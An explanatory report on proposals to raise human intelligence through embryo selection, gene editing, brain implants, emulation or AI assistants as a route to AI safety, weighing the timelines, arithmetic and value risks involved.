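# Making humans smarter as an AI safety strategy, and the danger of strengthening bad rulers

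## What is intelligence augmentation, and why is it proposed as a route to AI safety?

Intelligence augmentation is any method that raises human ability to solve problems, whether by changing the brain or by giving it tools. Even pencil and paper count, since most adults can use them to multiply two four-digit numbers, which few can do in their heads. More recently, some people who expect artificial intelligence to become dangerous have suggested that augmentation might protect humanity from it. They want governments to halt AI development and use the time to make humans smarter.

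In this debate, strong augmentation means a gain of roughly 30 to 50 IQ points or more, which would make a person of average intelligence very gifted and able, for example, to do research mathematics. Advanced AI means a single system that matches or exceeds the best human experts in most intellectual work, including fields as different as tax law and structural engineering. A chess program that beats every grandmaster doesn't qualify, because it can only play chess.

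Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity intend. Managers face a similar problem when they pay call centre staff a bonus for short calls and the staff start hanging up on customers. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. An asteroid that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe, and so would a permanent worldwide tyranny. The 1918 influenza killed tens of millions of people but was not an existential catastrophe, because humanity recovered.

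### How rare is a high IQ?

Test makers set the average IQ at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, at 15 points. If scores follow the bell-shaped normal curve, high scores thin out faster and faster:

| IQ | Standard deviations above average | People at or above this score |
|---|---|---|
| 115 | 1 | about 1 in 6 |
| 130 | 2 | about 1 in 44 |
| 145 | 3 | about 1 in 740 |
| 175 | 5 | about 1 in 3.5 million |
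| 205 | 7 | about 1 in 780 billion |

In a city of a million people, about 1,350 have IQs at least three standard deviations above the mean. An IQ of 205 is seven standard deviations above it. Only about one person in 780 billion would score that high, and since that is nearly a hundred times the number of people now alive, we would expect nobody alive to do so. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956) reproduced the distribution of scores that the test designer David Wechsler had found among adults, and remarked that few people scored above 150 and none above 200. IQ ranks people against one another, so a score of 205 is an extrapolation and gives little idea of what such a mind could do.

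### Brains, tools and the assistant in between

Changes to the brain include selecting or editing the genes of embryos, implanting devices, and whole-brain emulation, which is a computer simulation of a scanned brain detailed enough to think as that brain did. Cognitive tools, such as writing or an AI assistant that does what its user asks, aid thinking from outside the brain. Unlike an improved brain, which stays with one person, a tool can pass to anyone who buys, copies or steals it.

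In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report for the US Air Force, the American engineer Douglas Engelbart (1962) listed four means of augmentation: physical artefacts, language, methods of working, and training in the use of the other three. By this definition, anyone who can read a map or draft a memo is already heavily augmented. To show what computers might add, he described an architect who makes every decision while working at a screen three feet across, helped by a computer he called the "clerk". The computer draws the hillside and the excavation, calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, and traces the future occupants' daily movements to find where they will get in each other's way.

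Suppose the clerk improves. It begins to suggest layouts, then whole buildings, and eventually its designs are better than any the architect could have drawn. The clerk still follows her orders, and together they solve harder problems than she could alone, so this is augmentation. But a clerk that can do the same in most other fields is also advanced AI. Engelbart noticed this overlap. He first rejected the term "intelligence amplification" because he did not mean to raise anyone's native intelligence, then accepted it, reasoning that the amplified intelligence belongs to the whole system of person, tools and methods. In that sense, he added, the development of artificial intelligence "has been going on for centuries".

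Some cognitive tools for augmentation would themselves be powerful AI assistants, which is a problem for anyone who sees augmentation as an alternative to AI. Assuming that such an assistant would be obedient means assuming that somebody has already solved at least part of the alignment problem. The safety proposals therefore rest mostly on changes to the brain. Cognitive tools matter more to the worry about bad rulers, because a tool that obeys a bad ruler makes that ruler more powerful.

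### From amplifier to safety proposal

Ashby wanted to amplify intelligence with machines rather than by changing brains. He compared his contemporaries to the Romans, who may have considered breeding stronger slaves when they needed the steam engine. A modern workman directs a thousand horsepower but supplies only about a tenth of one with his own muscles, a ratio of 10,000 to 1. Ashby calculated that if an "intelligence-amplifier" multiplied an ordinary IQ of 100 by the same ratio, its user would have an IQ of a million.

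Ashby's design treats problem solving as selection. Any random process will produce the right answer sooner or later. A child who doodles long enough will write down a true equation along with many false ones, and the mathematician's skill lies in discarding the false ones. A small selection can also set off a larger one. A man who chooses between two plumbers makes a one-bit selection, and his secretary then finds the plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory, a selection of 15.6 bits. In Ashby's machine, the designer makes the small selection by specifying what would count as a solution. A random source supplies candidates, and the machine discards them until it reaches a state that meets the conditions and stays there. Ashby had tried the principle in a device called the Homeostat, which searched about 300,000 random settings for combinations that would keep four needles steady. He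 had not worked out those combinations beforehand.

Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) explains where an intelligence amplifier's extra power comes from. A crane driver lifts a load with power from coal or oil. In an intelligence amplifier, something other than the user likewise does most of the selecting, so most people would now call Ashby's machine AI. His example shows why that is a worry. He imagined asking for a society with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and a minimum family income above £500 a year. Plenty of societies could meet those conditions and still be horrible to live in.

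In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) proposed a partnership in which people set the goals and judge the results while computers do the routine work in between. He placed it between machines that merely extend the human arm or eye and machines that think for themselves. In 1957 he had recorded his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, by hunting for information, converting figures and plotting graphs. He admitted that he was the only subject and hoped he was not typical. Licklider did not expect the partnership to last, and conceded that machines alone might do most of the thinking in the distant future. He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone would do little of military significance before 1980. That left about 15 years to use the partnership, though he said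 the figure might be 10 or 500.

Engelbart's programme, two years later, had no such end date. He proposed to pursue the quickest gains first and use each one to help achieve the next, starting with better tools for computer programmers, who could then build even better tools.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made the contrast with AI explicit in *Technological Singularity* (1993), which listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers that "wake up", networks that do so together with their users, very intimate links between person and machine, and biological improvement of the human intellect. He called the approach through networks and interfaces Intelligence Amplification (IA). He thought it was probably much easier than AI because it starts from humans, in whom evolution had already solved the hardest problems. He also expected advances in either field to help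 the other, so he did not present them as alternatives. Vinge had hoped to find that IA was clearly safer, but did not. He wrote that amplified individuals could form "a rather sinister elite", and that a mind built from nothing might even turn out gentler than one descended from humans.

Augmentation was proposed as a safety measure by people who had first tried to build AI as fast as they could. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two colleagues founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 with that aim. According to MIRI's 2024 strategy update, they assumed that greater intelligence entails greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute shifted its work to the alignment problem. If intelligence does not bring morality with it, smarter humans will also need some other reason to behave well. MIRI's answer is that they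 would keep the ordinary human motives they started with.

Yudkowsky later said, in an exchange with the writer Wei Dai in the comments on MIRI's 2024 update, that he no longer believed people at their current level of ability could solve alignment, even with 30 to 50 years of hard work. He argued that intelligence augmentation would have to come first, because present institutions cannot tell real alignment research from bogus research. A MIRI footnote attributes to him and his colleague Nate Soares the same view that humanity should enhance its abilities before attempting technical alignment. Dai fairly replied that, if Yudkowsky is right about institutions, policymakers cannot tell whether he is right about alignment either, so he should also give them other reasons to slow AI down.

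### Two strategies under one name

Yudkowsky's interview with Daniel Faggella on the podcast The Trajectory is titled *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which is roughly what this report means by advanced AI, so the title may confuse readers who thought augmentation was an alternative to AI. The term "augmentation" is used for two different plans.

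One plan is to forgo advanced AI, permanently or for the foreseeable future, and augment human intelligence instead. Smarter people would do the science and solve the problems for which others want AI. The plan needs a ban on advanced AI that never lapses. Vinge described the appeal of a similar idea when he wrote of the hope "that humans themselves would become their own successors".

The other plan, which Yudkowsky and MIRI defend, is to augment humans before advanced AI is built. The mathematician Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (tsvibt, 2025) summarises it in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, where "HIA" means human intelligence amplification. Somebody delays advanced AI, though the delay is unstable, and very smart people solve alignment during the delay. In MIRI's version, given in *Why would making humans smarter help?* on the If Anyone Builds It website, a large number of augmented researchers would work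 on the problem for years or decades. They would not have to become superintelligent, only smart enough to work out how to build a superintelligence that is aligned and stays aligned.

MIRI says the AI companies must shut down first, because augmented researchers could not win a race against them, and that the plan does not address a disaster in 2028 or 2032. It considers augmentation one of several options that deserve money, and If Anyone Builds It says it is "very uncertain" whether the plan would work. MIRI also argues that a cognitive tool strong enough to do the alignment research on people's behalf would have to be smart enough to be dangerous. It therefore wants to avoid AI assistants for alignment researchers, even though they count as augmentation under the broad definition.

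MIRI has in mind researchers "one or two steps beyond" Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann, and even strong augmentation would leave an average person well short of that. A gain of 50 IQ points would take someone from 100 to 150, a score that about 1 person in 2,300 reaches without help. The same gain would take a scientist from 145 to 195, a score that the normal curve predicts for about one person in 8 billion. A safety plan of this kind therefore depends on who receives the augmentation as well as on how large the gain is.

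The two plans can also fail in different ways. Augmentation instead of AI fails if anyone ever builds the machines. Augmentation before AI can still succeed after the ban ends if the researchers have finished their work by then, but it results in a superintelligence, and everything depends on whether the researchers got it right. It also gives a small group a great deal of control, and MIRI concedes that people may reasonably fear a power grab.

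Much of the dispute concerns three claims, the first made by supporters of augmentation and the other two by critics. In the second claim, a "ruler" is a person or small group with decisive power over a state or another dominant organisation.

- Smarter humans are safer than advanced AI.
- Augmentation magnifies the harm done by bad rulers.
- Human values are no more reliable than machine values.

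Someone can accept the first two claims, believing that smarter humans are a better bet than advanced AI while fearing what a dictator would do with them. The third claim is a more fundamental challenge, because the case for smarter humans assumes that human values are a safer starting point than an AI's.

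## How far could human intelligence be raised, and how soon?

Parents who use IVF can already pay a company to predict each embryo's IQ, then choose the embryo with the highest prediction. This is the only genetic method of augmentation on sale in late 2026. Under good conditions, it adds about six points to a child's expected IQ. Strong augmentation would need a gain five to nine times as large. People who hope for a gain that large are counting on repeated selection in the laboratory, hundreds of edits to an embryo's DNA, or a treatment for adults that nobody has yet invented.

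### Choosing among embryos

In IVF, doctors fertilise eggs outside the body and transfer an embryo to the womb a few days later. Before the transfer, the clinic can take a few cells from each embryo for DNA testing. A company then calculates a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. For intelligence, it estimates those effects using data from adults who gave DNA and took a reasoning test.

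Breeders have a formula for the average gain from this kind of choice:

gain = selection intensity × accuracy of the score × spread of the trait

Selection intensity is how far the best of a group stands above the group's average, in standard deviations. The tallest of ten randomly chosen men is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations taller than the average man, so for ten embryos the intensity is 1.54. Accuracy is the correlation between the score and the trait. A score that explains 12 per cent of the variation in IQ has a correlation of √0.12, or about 0.35. The spread has to be the spread among siblings, because all the embryos have the same parents. Siblings show half the genetic variance of the general population, so their standard deviation is 0.71 times as large, and one standard deviation of IQ is 15 points. For the best of ten embryos, then:

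1.54 × √0.12 × 0.71 × 15 ≈ 5.7 IQ points

That is an average over many families. If siblings' IQs correlate at 0.5, about one time in three the chosen child will still score lower than a randomly chosen sibling would have.

A great deal depends on the score. According to The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, the best IQ score then available explained only 4.9 per cent of the variation. The 12 per cent comes from Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*. Gwern, in *Embryo selection*, pooled earlier studies and estimated that the common variants used in such scores explain about 33 per cent between them, which would be the ceiling for a perfect score. Here is what the formula gives for each figure, in IQ points:

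| Number of embryos | Score explains 4.9% | Score explains 12% | Score explains 33% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 4.3 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 5.7 | 9.4 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 9.3 | 15.3 |
| 1,000 | 7.6 | 12.0 | 19.8 |

Choosing from a thousand embryos instead of ten only doubles the gain, and even a perfect genetic score would then add well under 30 IQ points. Few couples have ten healthy embryos to choose from, and a hundred or more would become realistic only if laboratories learned to grow human eggs from ordinary cells.

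Earlier estimates differed mainly because they were based on better or worse polygenic scores. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2014) imagined a future in which scientists had found most of the relevant variants and a couple's embryos differed in predicted IQ with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The best of ten would then gain 1.54 × 7.5, or 11.5 points. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Karavani and colleagues (2019) used existing scores. They estimated a gain of about three IQ points, or 2.9 centimetres for parents who selected for height, according to Al Majalla's *How much would you pay for a smarter baby?* They also checked their theory against data from large families. Gwern also estimated about three points, using the best score of 2016.

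Researchers still disagree about the most that embryo selection could raise IQ. Gwern's figure of 33 per cent for the share of variation in IQ explained by common variants gives a gain of about nine points for the best of ten embryos. The Infinitesimal's simulation of 100,000 families gives six, because it starts from a study of siblings in which common variants explained only 14 per cent. Part of the gap arises because genetic scores pick up family background as well as biology. If a variant happens to be common in families that have been well off for generations, and their children do well on tests, it will be included in the score even if it does nothing in the brain. The variant then helps to predict which of two strangers has the higher IQ, but it is useless for choosing between two embryos who would grow up in the same house.

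According to *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk*, a review article, this problem mostly affects cognitive and behavioural traits, while predictions of disease lose much less accuracy. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* argues that a company comparing embryos from one family should first test its score on pairs of siblings. If the 12 per cent score lost a third of its correlation among siblings, the gain from ten embryos would fall from 5.7 to 3.8 points.

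Poor tests, by contrast, make the estimates too low. When someone retakes an IQ test a month later, the two results differ by eight points on average, and no genetic score can predict that noise. If only 60 per cent of the variation in test results reflects real differences in ability, a score that explains 14 per cent of the variation in results explains about 23 per cent of the variation in ability, and the best of ten embryos gains nearly eight points instead of six. So three to nine points is a fair range for ten embryos, depending on the relative size of the two corrections.

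Young and colleagues (2022), whose analysis The Infinitesimal discusses, separated the effect that genetic variants have in a child from the effect associated with the same variants in the parents. For cognitive ability, the correlation between the two effects was −0.59. Taken literally, this means that variants that raise a child's ability when the child carries them tend to be associated with lower ability in the child when the parents carry them. Hidden bias in the data is a more likely explanation than such strange biology, but if the studies contain that much bias, some of it is probably in the polygenic scores too.

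The market has grown regardless. Orchid Health in California reports only health risks, while Herasight also predicts height, longevity and IQ, according to WAER (2026). Nucleus, in New York, also tests embryos for intelligence, according to Live Science (2026), which puts the cost of one IVF cycle in the United States at tens of thousands of dollars before the genetic tests. The screening itself can cost as much as $50,000 (Small, 2026, *Parents Are Paying $50,000 to Pick Their Babies’ Eye Color and IQ*). *Three models for the regulation of polygenic scores in reproduction* (Munday and Savulescu, 2021) lists the UK, Australia, Italy, Switzerland and France among the countries that permit embryo selection only to avoid disease.

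### From six points to fifty

Breeders produce large changes by repeating selection over many generations. A human generation takes 25 years or more, so some researchers want to run the generations in a dish. One version, iterated meiotic selection, relies on meiosis, the process by which the body makes eggs and sperm. In meiosis, a cell shuffles its two sets of chromosomes and passes on a single mixed set. Technicians would trigger meiosis in cultured cells, score the resulting cells, fuse the best ones and trigger meiosis again. After enough rounds they would have a cell with far more IQ-raising variants than any child would inherit by chance.

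Benson-Tilsen measures the strength of selection in standard deviations of the polygenic score across the whole population. On that measure, choosing the best of ten embryos achieves 1.54 × 0.71, or about 1.1. He estimates that iterated meiotic selection could achieve more than 10, for very roughly $100,000 and a few months' work, once someone learns to induce meiosis in cells that will go on growing in culture. A score that explains 12 per cent of the variation has a correlation with IQ of a little over a third, so:

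10 × 1/3 × 15 = 50 IQ points

To gain as much from a single batch of embryos, a couple would have to choose among more than 10⁴⁰ of them.

Fifty points is about 3.3 standard deviations. Benson-Tilsen aims to create many people seven standard deviations above the mean, which would take very gifted parents, better scores or twice as much selection.

Germline editing would build a similar genome by changing the DNA directly. Tools such as CRISPR cut DNA at a chosen place, and the sequence changes when the cell repairs the cut. Gwern observed in *Embryo editing for intelligence* that selection needs a batch of embryos to choose from, whereas editing can work on one. He has since marked that analysis, begun in 2016, as obsolete and refers readers to *Heritable polygenic editing* by Visscher and colleagues (2025). *How to Make Superbabies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the boldest claim,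 arguing that with a million genomes matched to IQ scores, 300 edits would be enough to give someone a stronger genetic predisposition towards genius than anyone who has ever lived.

Editing on that scale is a long way off. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui claimed to have edited the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. Soon after his announcement, three leading gene-editing scientists said intelligence was too complex to engineer, according to MIT Technology Review's *We won’t use CRISPR to make super-smart babies*. Since 2015, Congress has barred the US Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. In SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight, which sells embryo selection, says that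 editing many genes at once "may be quite a few years away".

Both routes then face the same obstacle, which Benson-Tilsen calls the main bottleneck. Chemical marks on a cell's DNA switch genes on and off, and eggs and sperm carry a particular pattern of marks that lets an embryo develop. A skin cell has the necessary genes but the wrong marks, and nobody fully understands which pattern a laboratory-made cell needs or how to create it. Laboratories might avoid this problem by reusing chromosomes from natural eggs and sperm, which already carry the correct marks.

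### Would the small effects keep adding up?

The 50-point estimate assumes that genetic effects add together in the same way far outside the range where anyone has measured them. About 95 per cent of people have IQs between 70 and 130. A straight line can fit their data very well and still be wrong at 180, where there are too few people to check it.

A commenter on *How to Make Superbabies* gave a reason why it might be wrong. Some variants may affect traits that work best at a middle level. If most people are slightly below that level, every variant that raises such a trait will be associated with a higher IQ, and a survey will correctly record each one as helpful. Putting them all into one embryo would push the traits past their best level, even though each variant on its own helps at the levels most people have now.

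It is also hard to tell which genetic variants cause higher IQ, and this matters more for editing than for selection. People inherit DNA in long stretches, so a variant with no effect on IQ may still predict high IQ because it is usually inherited with a nearby variant that raises it. Selection keeps the whole stretch, so it usually captures the useful variant too, but editing only the variant with no effect would not raise IQ.

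Scores can also go out of date. The adults in the surveys grew up decades ago, and *Gattaca as a lens on contemporary genetics* describes how a changed environment can weaken the link between the score and the trait. Selecting for one trait can also shift another. A side effect too small to notice in the best of ten embryos would be about nine times larger in Benson-Tilsen's scheme, if side effects add up the way he expects the benefits to.

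An older objection from evolution, sometimes called Algernon's law after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story whose artificial genius doesn't last, is that if a simple change to the brain made people cleverer without drawbacks, natural selection should already have made it. Benson-Tilsen accepts the principle and lists ways around it. Natural selection is weak, so it leaves many slightly harmful mutations in place, and laboratories could select much more strongly. A brain that used more energy might have starved its owner on the savannah but would do no harm where food is plentiful. People may also want intelligence even where it doesn't help them have more descendants.

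Height gives the optimists some support. The basketball player Shawn Bradley, who was about seven standard deviations taller than average, carries an extreme number of common genetic variants that raise height, so small effects on height can keep adding up well beyond the normal range. But he is one man, and researchers studied him because he was tall. They would have missed people with just as many of the variants who grew to an ordinary height.

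The 50-point gain is therefore an extrapolation from a formula that researchers have tested only over small gains. The arithmetic is sound, and nobody has shown that the gain would stop at 10 or 20 points. But the first real test would be the first strongly selected children, and the results would take years.

### Treating adults

A treatment for adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, and the patients could consent to it. The most direct idea is to edit IQ-raising variants into the cells of a living brain. Benson-Tilsen puts an "optimistic ceiling" on this of two or three standard deviations (30 to 45 IQ points), which would count as strong augmentation, but he doubts that anyone will reach it. Many of the relevant genes act in childhood and are no longer active in adults. Editing tools also damage some of the DNA they touch, and as of 2026 nobody had solved the problem of getting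 them past the skull and the brain's other defences into enough cells.

Brain implants are further advanced as devices, but it is less clear how they would make anyone smarter. Companies such as Neuralink are developing them mainly for people with paralysis or blindness. An implant that links a brain to a computer needs software to make use of the signals, and nobody knows how to write software that improves on what the neurons were doing. Benson-Tilsen therefore thinks it is more promising to connect brain tissue to other brain tissue, so that the neurons can learn to use the link. He notes that long-distance wiring takes up about a tenth of a rodent's brain and half of a human's, so extra connections between distant regions might matter a lot. The same technique could join two people's brains, with perhaps a hundredth as many connections.

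Current brain implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections, and Benson-Tilsen thinks a major effect on problem solving would probably need more than a million. Inserting electrodes also tends to kill neurons. By his account, the number killed for each one recorded (the "butcher number") is above one, which rules out simply adding more electrodes. He gives no estimate in IQ points for any of these devices, and no trial has provided one.

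Surgeons might instead transplant new neurons. Benson-Tilsen suggests more than 100 million, about 0.1% of the roughly 86 billion in a human brain. Nobody yet knows how to grow good neurons or get them to connect usefully with the rest of the brain. A drug might also return an adult brain to the learning state of childhood, if a small set of chemical signals controls that state. Benson-Tilsen says he has not studied this idea enough to know whether it makes sense.

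Benson-Tilsen dismisses brain training, sleep and drugs sold as cognitive enhancers, mostly with the word "weaksauce". He argues that they bring a tired or distracted person back up to normal, while strong augmentation has to raise the best that a person can do. He says removing lead from drinking water is worth doing for its own sake but won't greatly raise humanity's maximum intelligence.

### Emulated brains and AI assistants

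If whole-brain emulation worked, its users could speed up the simulated brain, copy it and experiment on the copies, so skull size would no longer limit the gain. An emulation that ran a thousand times faster than a brain would do a year's thinking in about nine hours. IQ points are a poor measure of this speedup, since the emulated person might have ideas sooner but no better than before.

No one can yet build such a simulation. Scientists partly understand what happens in a neuron in under a second, but Benson-Tilsen says that nobody knows much about the processes lasting more than five seconds, on which sustained thought depends. Whole-system tests would be extremely expensive. He also considers emulation the most dangerous method on his list, because a half-finished emulation could be a major advance in AI and copying errors could distort the person's values.

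AI assistants are the only form of augmentation that large numbers of people already use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Releases of finished software rose by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads. The assistants plainly sped up coding, but deciding what was worth building and getting it finished seem to have remained as slow as before.

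In 2024, Benson-Tilsen dismissed language models as a route to strong augmentation with a single "no". He argues that writing, search engines and other external tools help with peripheral parts of thinking, but that nobody can observe the central activity well enough to redesign it. Language models have improved enormously since then, but a tool that could supply the missing insight would itself be close to advanced AI, like the improved version of Engelbart's clerk.

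### Would augmented researchers arrive in time?

The methods most likely to give large gains would work only on people not yet born. Even a very gifted child needs at least 20 years to become a researcher, and longer to become a good one. So the case for augmentation depends on when advanced AI arrives, and forecasters disagree about that by decades.

The shortest AI timelines rely on recent trends. METR, which tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can complete with a 50% success rate, in hours of skilled human work. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it put one model at 16 hours or more, but warned that its tests are unreliable above that length. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. If that pace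 continued, in the second half of 2028 AI would be completing tasks that take a person a full working year.

That is an extrapolation. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher lists several mistakes people make with such trends, such as following a line with no clear finish or treating a forecast of what AI could do as a forecast of what it will do. In July 2026, the median forecast from about 1,900 people on the forecasting site Metaculus was that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032.

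The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects a much longer wait for artificial general intelligence. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), its median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that it exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the experts' median year was 2050, while superforecasters, who have strong records on other questions, gave 2047. The panel's definition is demanding, since AI must outperform a professional in the top tenth of every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute says in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

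A child conceived today would be one year old in late 2028, five in October 2032 and about 23 in 2050. She would be old enough to help only on the last of these dates, and embryo selection would have given her about six extra IQ points. The children with 50 extra points can't be conceived until someone solves the problems described above.

This is a strong objection, but it doesn't reduce the value of augmentation to zero. Suppose that extra funding would produce a working group of augmented researchers in 2050 instead of 2060. The funding makes a difference only if AI arrives during that decade. If it arrives earlier, the researchers are too late either way, and if it arrives later, they are ready either way. Say that 12 per cent of the probability falls in those ten years, that AI carries a 50 per cent risk of catastrophe without the researchers, and that they would halve it:

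0.12 × (0.50 − 0.25) = 0.03

The risk falls by three percentage points. The 12 per cent chance of AI arriving in the 2050s is not an extreme assumption, since it is roughly what you get if AI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving in each year from now on, provided it hasn't arrived already. If the yearly chance is 10 per cent, the chance of AI arriving in the 2050s is only about 5 per cent, and the risk falls by only 1.3 points.

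Benson-Tilsen's *The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022) gives a more detailed version. In his model, someone invents a method of augmentation, but it produces no useful results for 20 years. The augmented people then work through ten successive stages of alignment research, each taking two years on average. Meanwhile, there is a 5 per cent chance each year of an AI catastrophe. Having the method in 5 years cuts the total risk by 2.3 percentage points compared with having it in 10, and by 4.2 compared with having it in 15. He considers even a few points a large benefit because humanity is at stake.

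He acknowledges that two of the model's assumptions favour augmentation: that catastrophe is certain unless the researchers finish, and that they always succeed if they have long enough. With the milder assumptions of the earlier example, in which augmentation halves a 50 per cent risk, his 2.3 points fall to about 0.6. His model also implies that the plan is unlikely to succeed. Even if the method exists in five years, the work takes another 40 on average, and the researchers finish before the catastrophe only about one time in ten.

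In his survey of methods, he answers the timing objection by arguing that humanity probably does have time, and that "delaying AGI only helps if you have an out". If governments pause AI for 20 years and nobody uses the time to prepare, they will face the same danger afterwards. Adult treatments might not be quicker, either. Nobody knows which changes would make an adult brain cleverer, and each experiment might take a year or more and yield a single data point. For genetic methods, the billions of people already alive in effect serve as the experiment. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?*, a research note on the Effective Altruism Forum, indirectly supports him by disputing the common view that donors should concentrate on the scenarios in which AI comes soonest.

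More funding might bring the date forward, and there has been little so far. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic grant-maker, planned to give $2 million to $4 million in 2026 to work on human self-enhancement and empowerment. If Anyone Builds It suggests that AI built specifically for biotechnology could also speed up the research. Even with more funding and faster research, children would still take as long to grow up.

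MIRI still argues for halting AI development first, even if AI could help make the augmentation possible. In Benson-Tilsen's model, if a ban removed the yearly 5 per cent risk for the next 20 years and the risk then returned, the researchers' chance of finishing in time would rise from about 10 per cent to 29 per cent. A five-year head start on augmentation would add only about two percentage points without the ban, and about seven with it.

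## Why might smarter humans be safer than advanced AI?

If augmented researchers arrive in time, they will be so much smarter than the people relying on them that hardly anyone else will be able to check their work. The same is true of advanced AI, so supporters of augmentation need a reason to trust such researchers more than advanced AI.

### Would augmented people keep human values?

If Anyone Builds It argues that humans come "pre-aligned". The smartest people have the same basic social motives as everyone else, and an augmented researcher would still have a human brain and human emotions. An AI may sound just as friendly, but its training could have left it with very different drives.

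In the note *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, Kaarel assumes that a mind's values depend fairly smoothly on how the mind is built, so a small change in structure makes only a small change in values. If people who grow up in today's societies have pretty good values, then slightly altered people in slightly altered societies should too. In Kaarel's archery analogy, we drew the target around the spot where the human arrow had already landed, so a sensible way to hit it again is to shoot a similar arrow in a similar way.

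Human values may not be good. Even if they are, the argument that smarter humans would be safer than advanced AI supports only small changes to people, not strong augmentation.

In *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (Beren, 2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that augmented humans would be harder to align than AI. People want power and status, and clever sociopaths already plot coups. Developers can read much of an AI's reasoning, restore an earlier version of it and run experiments on as many copies as they like, but parents can do none of this with a child. He also asks whether, if a tenth of the augmented children grew up to be brilliant sociopaths, we would execute them or lock them up for life.

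Beren also points out that genetic selection controls only the genome, and that nobody knows in detail how genes shape character. Surveys can't make up for this at extreme levels of intelligence, because too few people have them. We have some idea how people with an IQ of 175 behave, but no idea how someone with an IQ of 205 would.

Value drift, an unplanned change in what a mind cares about, might grow with the size of the enhancement. Suppose, for illustration, that the genetic variants that raise IQ also lower compassion by a twentieth of a standard deviation for each standard deviation of IQ. Six extra IQ points would then lower compassion by 0.02 standard deviations, which nobody would notice. Fifty points would lower it by 0.17, and a gain of seven standard deviations (105 points) by 0.35. About 1.5 per cent of people with 50 extra points would be as low in compassion as today's lowest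 1 per cent, as would about 2.4 per cent of those with the larger gain. The real effect might be zero, or the variants might increase compassion.

A commenter on Kaarel's note would accept 1 per cent of augmented people being psychopaths, because the others could deal with them and because psychopaths don't want a hostile AI to kill them either. The commenter would also happily hand the future to about ten of their own enhanced clones, each edited differently so that no single mistake would affect them all. These arguments are reassuring about a group whose members watch one another, but less so if a psychopath ends up running it.

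A whole-brain emulation would start out closer to a known person than an embryo does, but it could end up much further away. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith counts an emulation as a success only if it preserves the person's motives as well as their abilities. Such an emulation would begin with the character of an adult whose friends and colleagues could vouch for it, whereas nobody can vouch for an embryo's character.

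But an emulation running a thousand times faster than a brain would live through 80 years in a month and 200 years in under three months. Nobody has ever lived to 200, so we don't know what that much experience does to a person's values. Its users could also keep altering it. *Biological superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests adding neurons to emulated brains, and claims that minds modeled on human ones would avoid the alignment problem entirely. One reply objects that such an upgrade might change a person more than the most radical psychedelic experience. If it did, we would have to work out how to preserve the person's identity instead of how to align an AI.

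An emulation also loses much of what makes a person's growth slow and hard to repeat:

| | AI system | Genetically augmented person | Whole-brain emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where do its values come from? | Training | Human genes and upbringing | One particular adult |
| Can anyone pause it or restore an earlier version? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Can anyone copy it? | Yes | No | Yes |
| How long does one more take? | Almost no time | About 20 years | Almost no time |

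Emulation would provide many of the controls that Beren finds lacking in humans, but an emulation with a bad character could be copied a thousand times within hours.

MIRI's claim is narrower than the claim in *Biological superintelligence*, since its researchers would stop well short of superintelligence. MIRI also expects trouble between humans to be manageable only if they are visibly altruistic from the start, gain intelligence slowly and work in a well-designed institution. Within those limits, "pre-aligned" seems a fair description of someone with 50 extra IQ points. The description becomes less certain with each further increase in intelligence, and MIRI's target, a step or two beyond Einstein, is at about the limit of the evidence from living people.

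### Would they know when they had solved it?

A researcher with excellent values could still build a disastrous superintelligence by mistake. According to If Anyone Builds It, when today's researchers believe they have a solution, that is weak evidence that they do. The book compares them to the alchemists, who were sure they were learning to turn lead into gold. Nuclear physicists really can do that, by knocking particles out of the atom's nucleus. Real knowledge ought to feel different from imaginary knowledge, but the alchemists couldn't tell them apart.

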